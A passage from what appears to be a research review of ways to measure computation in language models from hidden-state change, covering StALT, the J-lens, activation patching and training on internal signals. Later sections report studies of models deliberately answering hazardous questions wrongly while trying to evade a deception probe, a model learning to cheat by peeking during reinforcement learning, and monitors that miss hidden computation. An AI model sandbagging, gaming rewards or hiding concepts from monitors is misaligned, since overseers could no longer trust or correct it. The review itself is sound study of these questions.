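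A fall in probability doesn't always mean that the reasoning has gone wrong, however. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, on addition problems. In one experiment, Dalton gave a version of the model part of a written solution and measured the log probability of the correct answer. For the earliest version with its own solutions to 100 problems, the averages were:

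| Reasoning supplied | Log probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | −0.15 |
| First third | −3.67 |
| First two-thirds | −6.83 |
| All | −1.18 |

Liu and colleagues' formula gives about −6.7 of progress for the first two-thirds of the reasoning and about +5.7 for the last third. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation may draw the model towards partial results. Working out one column of a sum can be necessary yet temporarily make the final answer less likely. This version of the model could also solve 99% of the problems without reasoning, so the probability had little room to rise.

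Liu and colleagues also used the measure to choose tokens during generation. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems from 40.8% to 56.7%, and accuracy improved in 31 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. But the correct answer isn't available while a model is solving a problem. They therefore rewrote the gain with Bayes' theorem:

$$v(s_i)=\log\frac{p(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},y)}{p(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

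In this form, the gain depends on how much more likely the token becomes when the model is given the answer. They estimated the numerator with a prompt worded as if it provides the answer, but with the answer left blank, because they had found the scores hardly depend on which answer the prompt contains. That makes the method practical, but it weakens the case that the scores measure progress. If a random answer gives nearly the same scores as the correct one, the scores must mostly reflect something else, such as the direct style of someone explaining a known solution.

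### What the hidden state represents

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for reading what a hidden state represents, which the size of its change does not show. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the hidden state.

The estimate uses a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how the final hidden states respond to small changes in an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

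$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}}\right]\qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h^l)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h^l)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output layer. The result is a ranked list of the words that the hidden state tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are specific to one text.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens also showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done". Temporal change could easily miss this, because a concept that stayed the same throughout the count would cancel out, while the changing number words would produce a large distance.

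Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations. When they suppressed the part of the hidden state that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it performed worse on more complex internal reasoning. Some parts of the hidden state therefore seem to matter more for reasoning than others.

The lens works best in the middle of the network. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next token. The basic version covers only single-token concepts. The lens's word lists describe what a hidden state does on average, so they don't prove that the model is using a concept in a given case.

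Dalton compared changes in the J-lens reading directly with changes in the residual stream. The three versions of Olmo came from successive stages of training, first on example responses, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for verifiably correct answers. At the same token in the same text, Dalton measured the change from version $a$ to version $b$ as

$$100\times\frac{\lVert h_b-h_a\rVert_2}{\lVert h_a\rVert_2}$$

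and also took the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two versions' J-lens readings.

The two measures broadly agree. In 30 calculations that used a carried digit, both were largest at the last of the three layers tested, just before the carried digit. Both were also larger for preference training than for the final stage. But some agreement is inevitable, because Dalton calculated the readings from the same hidden states, using the same lens and output layer for every version. A stricter test would look for cases where the hidden state changes a lot but the reading hardly changes.

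These are changes between training stages, not between successive tokens, so the agreement doesn't validate temporal change. They do show that a larger change isn't necessarily an improvement. Accuracy with written reasoning fell from 84.1% to 80.8% with preference training, which changed the hidden states more, then rose to 93.1% with the final stage, which changed them less. The three figures come from somewhat different sets of problems, because Dalton counted only completed answers.

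The readings can also show what the model is computing. In "8 + 1 (carry) = 9", the reading before the carried digit favoured the word "carry" and ranked the digit 1 in 82nd place. Before the result, the reading gave 9 a probability of 0.848. In "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the reading favoured 14, the subtotal without the carry.

But these readings depend heavily on the output layer. For the same hidden states in the final version of Olmo, the carried digit had a median rank of 49,591 with the model's own final normalisation and output layer, and 2 with those of the base model. Dalton therefore treats the readings as approximate descriptions.

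### Changing the hidden states

Most of the measures above come from recording a run of the model without altering it. Recordings can't establish that a change in the representation contributes to the answer, because something else, such as the wording of the text, may produce both. Ablation tests the contribution directly by removing part of the computation and checking whether the output gets worse. Activation patching replaces activations instead, and can be a more specific test because the experimenter can predict which new answer the replacement should produce.

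Dalton's experiments on carrying illustrate why readable information isn't enough. Probes could predict whether a column received a carry with an accuracy of 71% to 74% at the end of the question, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Dalton then tried to change the answer in three ways:

- Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it in a random direction.
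- Swapping a learned part of the hidden state between two problems gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases for the earliest version and 12.5% for the final one.
- Replacing the hidden states of eight tokens with those from a problem with the opposite carry never gave the predicted answer in 64 cases.

These failures don't show that the model ignores the carry. The information may be spread over more tokens or layers than Dalton replaced, or the model may not add column by column. A successful patch is good evidence that a hidden state matters, but a patch may fail only because the experimenter replaced the wrong states.

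Ablation can also miss the model's use of information that is available elsewhere. When Dalton blocked the model's attention to the sentence that used a carry, this harmed the answer about as much as blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the one that had worked out the carry reduced the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair of sentences reduced it to 78.6%. Blocking the two carry sentences also affected other digits and left more answers unfinished, so some of the drop came from general disruption.

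Causal tests also take a lot of compute. A 5,000-token trace in a 36-layer model contains 180,000 hidden states. Testing each one separately would take that many partial reruns, whereas StALT takes only one run. Before the final patching test, Dalton tried 31 layer boundaries and three lengths of text on 16 problems. Patching also works best with pairs of problems that differ in one known respect, which are easy to construct for addition but not for a long proof.

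Temporal change takes little compute to measure, so it could help researchers choose where to intervene. They could rank the positions in a trace by temporal change, then patch a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. If patches at high-scoring positions changed the answer much more often than patches at low-scoring ones, temporal change would be a useful guide to computation that affects the answer. The patches at low-scoring positions would show how often it misses such computation.

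### Comparison with temporal change

No published study appears to have compared token-to-token change with any of these measures on the same traces. Furuya and Tanimura's baselines include none of them. Chen and colleagues cite Vilas and colleagues but did not test the deep-thinking ratio against Vilas and colleagues' signals.

The closest available comparison between StALT and the deep-thinking ratio is on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, where both research groups also tested token count. Both measures predicted correctness less well than token count did. The deep-thinking ratio had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy, compared with 0.85 for shorter responses. StALT's results are AUROCs and the deep-thinking ratio's are correlations between group averages, which are on different scales, so we can't rank the two measures against each other.

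The table shows which meanings of computation each measure can support. It leaves out the amount of arithmetic, which none of them measures.

| Measure | Writing to the stream | Effect on output | New information | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal change | Only if it differs between tokens | No | No | No |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Only if it changes the prediction in late layers | On the next token | No | No |
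| Vector length | Net total, including the embedding | No | No | No |
| Hidden-state prediction loss | No | No | Yes, relative to the prior | No |
| Multiple Token Divergence | No | On the next token | Partly, relative to a shallow head | No |
| Answer-probability gain | No | Of the written text on the answer | No | Yes, if the answer is known |
| J-lens | No | Average tendency | Shows content, but not whether it is new | Only with interpretation |
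| Ablation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Activation patching | No | Yes | Shows what a hidden state contributes | If the replaced value is a step in the solution |

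## From representational change to claims about thinking

Someone could draw four larger conclusions from measurements of representational change, but each needs an additional premise. The conclusions are that a model was deliberating, that nothing hidden was happening where little changed, that the score can be used to select answers or train a model, and that the model has an inner life while it writes.

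### Deliberation

Furuya and Tanimura measured the distance between successive hidden states, but they write that in reasoning models "internal deliberation manifests as broad temporal fluctuations" and end by presenting their work as a way to study a "latent deliberation phase". Elsewhere they are more careful, claiming only that StALT can capture part of the computation behind reasoning and leaving a full mechanistic account to future work.

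Vilas and colleagues mostly claim that their signals predict correct answers, and their data support this. They go further in saying that the link between Cumulative Change and wrong answers "mechanistically grounds" earlier observations about long, varying traces. A correlation of −0.38 doesn't identify a mechanism and could result from differences in trace length.

Deliberating normally means settling on one of several open options by working through them. To show that a model deliberates, researchers would need evidence that its hidden states represent alternative outcomes and influence which one it reaches.

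Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* At each token of a solution, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model finish the text many times and recorded how often each final answer came up. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, which the model could still reach until it wrote that it would calculate the "loss". After that, a 3% loss was by far the most likely answer.

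They then tried to steer the model to the correct answer. They averaged the hidden states of 500 solutions that ended in a 3% profit, subtracted the average for 500 that ended differently, and added the resulting vector to the model's hidden states from a chosen token onwards. This often worked when they started before the word "loss" and almost never when they started after it. Across the tokens of this solution, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have given the correct answer without steering, with both on logarithmic scales.

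The hidden states therefore seem to influence the outcome before it is decided. But the text changes at the same point, and a model that has just written "loss" may be hard to steer towards a profit just because of that word. The correlation also comes from a single problem, and the steering experiments covered only four problems.

Another experiment, by Zur and colleagues, did more to separate the hidden states from the text. They trained probes to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama's hidden states, and other probes to predict the same distribution from the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B, which had only read Llama's text. On ten problems, the prediction error (a KL divergence) was 0.11 with Llama's hidden states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. About nine-tenths of the improvement over this baseline was therefore available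 from the text alone. The rest may be information about Llama's own alternatives, or Gemma, the smaller model, may be worse at reading the text.

This is closer to evidence of deliberation than temporal change is, because it identifies which outcomes the hidden states distinguish. Combining the two approaches could test whether temporal change indicates deliberation. If it does, the change should be larger at a word such as "loss" when that word decides the answer than when the answer is already settled.

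### Small changes and hidden computation

When StALT fell during fine-tuning, Furuya and Tanimura suggested that the model had come to rely less on "internal updates". Chen and colleagues describe what the layers do after a token's prediction has settled as "resembling less thinking". Someone monitoring a model could easily conclude that nothing is happening at low-scoring tokens, though neither group claims this.

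The conclusion follows only if all computation that matters raises the score. Experiments with filler tokens give reason to doubt this, because a model's answer can depend on hidden states at a row of dots, where the tokens and predictions hardly vary.

For a monitor, this error can be serious and hard to notice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces contain hidden computation that people would want to know about, and five of those have low scores. The monitor clears the 800 lowest-scoring traces, including these five, and people review the other 200. Because 99.4% of the cleared traces are harmless, the monitor seems reliable even though it missed half of the traces with hidden computation. Reviewers will soon notice false alarms among the traces they read, but they won't find the misses unless they also check the cleared traces.

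To justify skipping review of low-scoring traces, researchers would have to test the score on traces with known hidden computation and report how many it misses. Until then, it is safer to use high scores only to select traces for extra review.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Experiments on whether models can control their internal states have a stronger design, because they test for a specific concept. In 2025, Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while not thinking about it. To test for "denim", for instance, the experimenter asks the model to talk about denim and records its hidden state just before the reply. The experimenter then subtracts the average hidden state for other words to get a concept vector, and measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the model's hidden states while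 it writes the sentence.

A replication tested 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. It supplied the written sentence in advance, so the text was identical whether the model was told to think about a word or not to think about it. The baseline was the similarity to vectors for unrelated words such as "umbrella". When told to think about the word, every model represented it more strongly than the baseline. When models were told not to, the similarity was near the baseline, though often slightly above zero.

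Temporal change would miss the concept if the model represented it equally at every token. In the largest Qwen3 models, the concept's representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, so a measurement near the output would not detect it either.

Calling this "thinking" overstates the finding. The effect showed no clear trend with model size and appeared even in a model with 270 million parameters, so it may have a simple cause. For example, the instruction might mark the word as something for attention heads to pick up. The similarity also doesn't show that the model used the concept for anything.

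The replication also tested whether models could hide a concept from a monitor. Two Qwen3 models were told to answer questions about hazardous knowledge incorrectly and general questions normally, while a probe scored their answers for deception. Telling the models to suppress the signal as well did not lower the probe's scores, and they kept giving wrong answers on purpose. This is encouraging, but the test covered only prompted behaviour in two models, and a model trained to evade the probe might succeed.

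Testing for a named concept also limits what a negative result can show. If a probe for deception finds nothing, the model may still be computing something else that matters.

### Selecting answers

A score can help choose between answers as long as it correlates with correctness for the model and problems at hand, whatever the reason for the correlation. Vilas and colleagues applied a threshold rule to the scores of finished traces. Averaged over three models and four versions of the score, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote by 5.6 points on the 30 AIME problems, 1.6 points on the route problems and 0.2 points on GPQA-Diamond. It also used 48% fewer tokens on average, because it could stop generating attempts early. The token saving is more convincing than the accuracy gain, which comes mostly from the smallest set of problems.

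### Training on the score

Furuya and Tanimura also suggest that their approach could provide a reward for reinforcement learning without labelled answers, and Vilas and colleagues suggest that theirs could guide fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. Using a score as the reward requires its link with correctness to hold throughout training, which is a much stronger condition than a correlation in existing traces. The model may learn to raise the score without reasoning any better. For instance, it might raise its StALT score just by alternating between very different words.

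Something like this happens when models train on their own confidence or agreement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a reward that goes to whichever answer is most common among a model's attempts. If that answer has probability $p$, each round of training pushes it towards

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises departures from the current model. With $\beta=1$, a probability of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not the answer is correct. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round.

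In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, this reward initially worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The most stable settings only delayed this collapse until around step 1,000. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer instead made answers too short, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse.

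*No Free Lunch* (2025) links the success of rewards based on a model's own certainty to the entropy of the starting model, and reports that base models adapt better than instruction-tuned ones. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to sustain the gains by comparing the certainty of several answers instead of rewarding average certainty directly. These results show that a useful predictor of correctness can be a poor reward, but they don't show that StALT would fail as one, because the rewards they tested depend on the model's predictions and not on movement between hidden states.

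A closer experiment is the one by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*. They used the effective rank of the final-layer hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions over which the states spread:

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the $j$-th singular value, which measures how far the hidden states extend in one direction. If they extend equally in two directions and not at all in others, the effective rank is 2. The researchers also measured how the effective rank grows as the answer gets longer.

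They added a bonus for high or growing effective rank to a reward for correctness. In reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage is how much better it did than expected. The bonus could add at most half the advantage's size, so an answer with an advantage of −1 could rise to −0.5 but never become positive. Compared with the same training method without it, the bonus raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks from 41.4% to 43.4% for a Llama model and from 57.7% to 59.8% for a Qwen model. With a second training method, the bonus added 1.9 and 1.1 points.

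The largest single gain was 21.4 points on a Chinese examination, but the percentages match a set of 14 questions, so the gain would be only three more correct answers. The Qwen model had scored even higher before any training.

Huang and colleagues also found that incorrect answers often had higher effective rank and faster growth than correct ones. The bonus therefore can't work simply by identifying correct answers. It may encourage the model to try more varied solutions, as the researchers intended, while the reward for correctness determines which solutions it keeps. Effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens, so the bonus may also favour longer answers. A random bonus of the same size and a bonus for length would be useful comparisons.

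Other methods use distances between hidden states, but not between those of successive tokens. *Silence the Judge* (2026) rewards answers whose final hidden state lies near the centre of the group, with no external check of correctness. If most of the group makes the same mistake, the centre could lie among wrong answers. *Right Makes Might* (2026) reduces this risk by rewarding similarity only among answers already verified as correct. In *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for intermediate steps based on straight-line distance did worse than one that only marked whether a step lay on a verified correct path. A reward based on a different distance did better than both, so whether such a reward helps can depend on the choice of distance.

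Training on an internal signal can work when the signal represents something specific. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a number puzzle in which a model could cheat by peeking. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the peeking rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising a representation associated with prohibited actions suppressed peeking, and honest solutions eventually reached 96% to 98%. Penalising a random direction had no such effect, so the result depended on what the representation encoded.

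A comparable test of StALT would train one copy of a model with a StALT bonus and another with a random bonus, in addition to rewarding both for correct answers. Training would have to continue well beyond the first gains. If StALT kept rising but accuracy on new problems did not, the model would have learned to raise the score without improving its reasoning.

### An inner life

Claims of this kind are rare in the research on representational change. The blog post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* comes closest to making one. It compares the role of patterns in a model's processing to that of emotions and bodily feelings in people, but says the comparison is about function, not conscious experience. It also suggests, with low confidence, that such patterns may contribute to the "felt sense of a model".

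The author asked Llama 3.2 3B to reason in five styles, including Socratic and analogical, while keeping the prose similar. A classifier using attention patterns and changes in the KV cache, among other features, identified the style about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Socratic style in about 65% of cases, while a language model that read only the text did so in 28%. When the system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning but the user asked for plain exposition, the features matched plain exposition. The classifier therefore seemed to detect what the model did, not just what the prompt contained.

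These results suggest that internal measurements can reveal something about processing that is hard to see in the text. But a classifier based on word counts did almost as well overall, at 68%. It did much worse on topics absent from its training data, where the internal features reached 78% in a related test. The author acknowledges that the evidence comes from one model and small samples.

Telling styles apart also doesn't show that the patterns function like emotions. To show that, researchers would have to change the patterns and find that recall or decisions change as an emotion-like function predicts. Even this result would not establish an inner life in the sense of experience. That would require a reason to think this kind of processing involves experience, which neither the classifier nor a distance between hidden states can provide.

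### Describing a measured change

A careful report would name the quantity, the model, the comparison and the alternatives that the experiment left open. For Furuya and Tanimura's result with Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, it could say:

The average L2 distance between successive hidden states, weighted toward layers that made larger changes, was larger for correct traces than for incorrect ones (AUROC 0.72, compared with 0.68 for shorter traces). The comparison did not hold the problem or the wording constant, and it did not test whether these differences affect the answer.

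For a passage with little movement, the equivalent would be:

> Successive hidden states changed less here than in the rest of the trace. We did not test whether later tokens depend on computation in this passage.
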